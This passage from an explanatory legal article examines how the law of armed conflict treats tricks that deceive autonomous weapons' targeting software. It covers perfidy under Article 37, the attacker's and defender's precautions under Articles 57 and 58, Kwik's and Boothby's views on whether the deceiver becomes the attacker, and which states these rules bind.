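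White, Kwik and Velenczei have the stronger case on the purpose of Article 37, but Price has the stronger case on its wording, to which a criminal court would probably give more weight. The disagreement matters most when no person is involved in the decision to strike and the false signal is one that only software recognises. If an operator calls off a strike because the screen shows an ambulance, the trick has deceived a person, and Kwik thought even in 2024 that this was easier to call perfidy. If the enemy misuses a real white flag, the separate rule on flags of truce applies, even if only a machine detects the flag.

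A related trick would make software count dozens of imaginary civilians on the roof of a headquarters, so that a strike would appear to kill too many people. Human shielding is unlawful, but Kwik's first instinct is that this trick doesn't qualify, because it puts no real civilian in danger. He accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

### Who must protect civilians when a strike goes astray?

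Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The American Directive 3000.09 has a similar requirement to stop or ask an operator, but it is a national policy.

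Article 58 requires a defender, as far as feasible, to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians.

Suppose a missile aimed at a dummy launcher kills people in the flats beside it. The attacker had a duty to check whether the launcher was real and to count the residents in its estimate of the harm. The defender should not have exposed the residents by placing the dummy there. The defender might argue that a plywood dummy is not a military objective, but it would still have a duty to take other precautions. One side's violation does not release the other from its duties. The attacker may have broken no rule if it made every feasible check and the harm it expected was not excessive.

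What an attacker can feasibly do depends partly on what it knows. Kwik argues that a weapon's owner is responsible only for countermeasures that it could foresee and identify. An army might be excused for a first mistake caused by an invisible pattern, but if it knows its enemy puts dummies beside roads, it has to plan for them. By the same reasoning, if an army lowers its detector's threshold knowing that most of the reported vehicles will then be civilian, it could hardly claim to have verified its targets unless someone checked each report.

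### When the deceiver becomes the attacker

Kwik argues that the side that deceives a weapon can itself be the attacker. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), he imagines an army that hands out copies of the 3D-printed turtle at a market. The occupier's automatic guns classify the turtles as rifles and kill the villagers holding them. He concludes that handing out the turtles was an unlawful attack on civilians, carried out with the occupier's guns.

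For less obvious cases, he looks at what the deceiver wanted and could foresee.

| What the deceiver wants | Is the deception itself an attack? |
|---|---|
| The weapon fires on its own side | Yes |
| The weapon fires on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| The weapon wastes its fire on anything else | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
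| The weapon overlooks the deceiver's forces | Usually not |

Whether a deceiver counts as an attacker matters because only an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A deceiver who is not an attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians and follow Article 58, but those duties are looser.

The *Oslo Manual* (2020), another expert guide, sets a stricter test in its rules on hacked weapons. Someone who interferes with a weapon takes on the attacker's duties if they choose its targets, or intend it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately. If they only foresee indiscriminate strikes, the duties stay with the weapon's owner, although the interference may still breach Articles 57 and 58. Bill Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, similarly distinguishes taking over a weapon from a "parry", which only diverts the violence from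 its intended target. He thinks someone who parries does not become the attacker.

Suppose an army lays mats beside a busy market road, patterned so that enemy drones report tanks. It wants the drones to waste their munitions and does not care what they hit. On Kwik's view, the army is attacking because the deaths are foreseeable, so it must first weigh the danger to the shoppers. Boothby would probably regard the mats as a parry and the drones' owner as still the attacker.

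Kwik goes further because the drones' owner may have no way to detect the pattern, so a duty on the owner alone would not protect the shoppers. But his test is hard to confine to computed patterns. An inflatable tank beside the same road would endanger the same people, and so would false information. Kwik himself cites the false intelligence that Britain sent to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. If foreseeable harm were always enough to make the deceiver an attacker, that deception would count as a British attack on Britain's own cities. Kwik could reply that a lawful ruse can still require precautions, but the *Oslo Manual* achieves much of that without calling the deceiver an attacker.

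### Which states the rules bind

No treaty deals specifically with patterns that deceive software. The two manuals record experts' views and do not bind states. Kwik's test and the claim that a machine's confidence counts both rest on scholars' arguments. It is settled that ordinary camouflage and decoys are lawful, and that killing an enemy by deceiving a person with a false claim to protection is banned.

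By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to be bound by Protocol I, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's edition of the treaties, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). The United States and Israel are among the states that have not joined, but they too are prohibited from killing by treachery, because lawyers generally regard the core of Article 37 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The Hague Regulations of 1907 had already prohibited killing or wounding an enemy "treacherously".

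The main difference is whether the ban on perfidy covers capture. Under the US military's law-of-war manual, quoted in CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a false claim to protection may be lawful when the purpose is to capture enemy personnel. The International Criminal Court's definition of the crime also omits capture.

Protocol I mainly covers wars between states, so it may not apply to an armed group that disguises its boats. But in 1995 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the ban on perfidy as customary law in internal conflicts too. It cited a Nigerian judgment that rebels must not pretend to be civilians during military operations. The International Criminal Court can also prosecute treacherous killing in internal conflicts, but the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international criminal law, lists no international case law on that crime.
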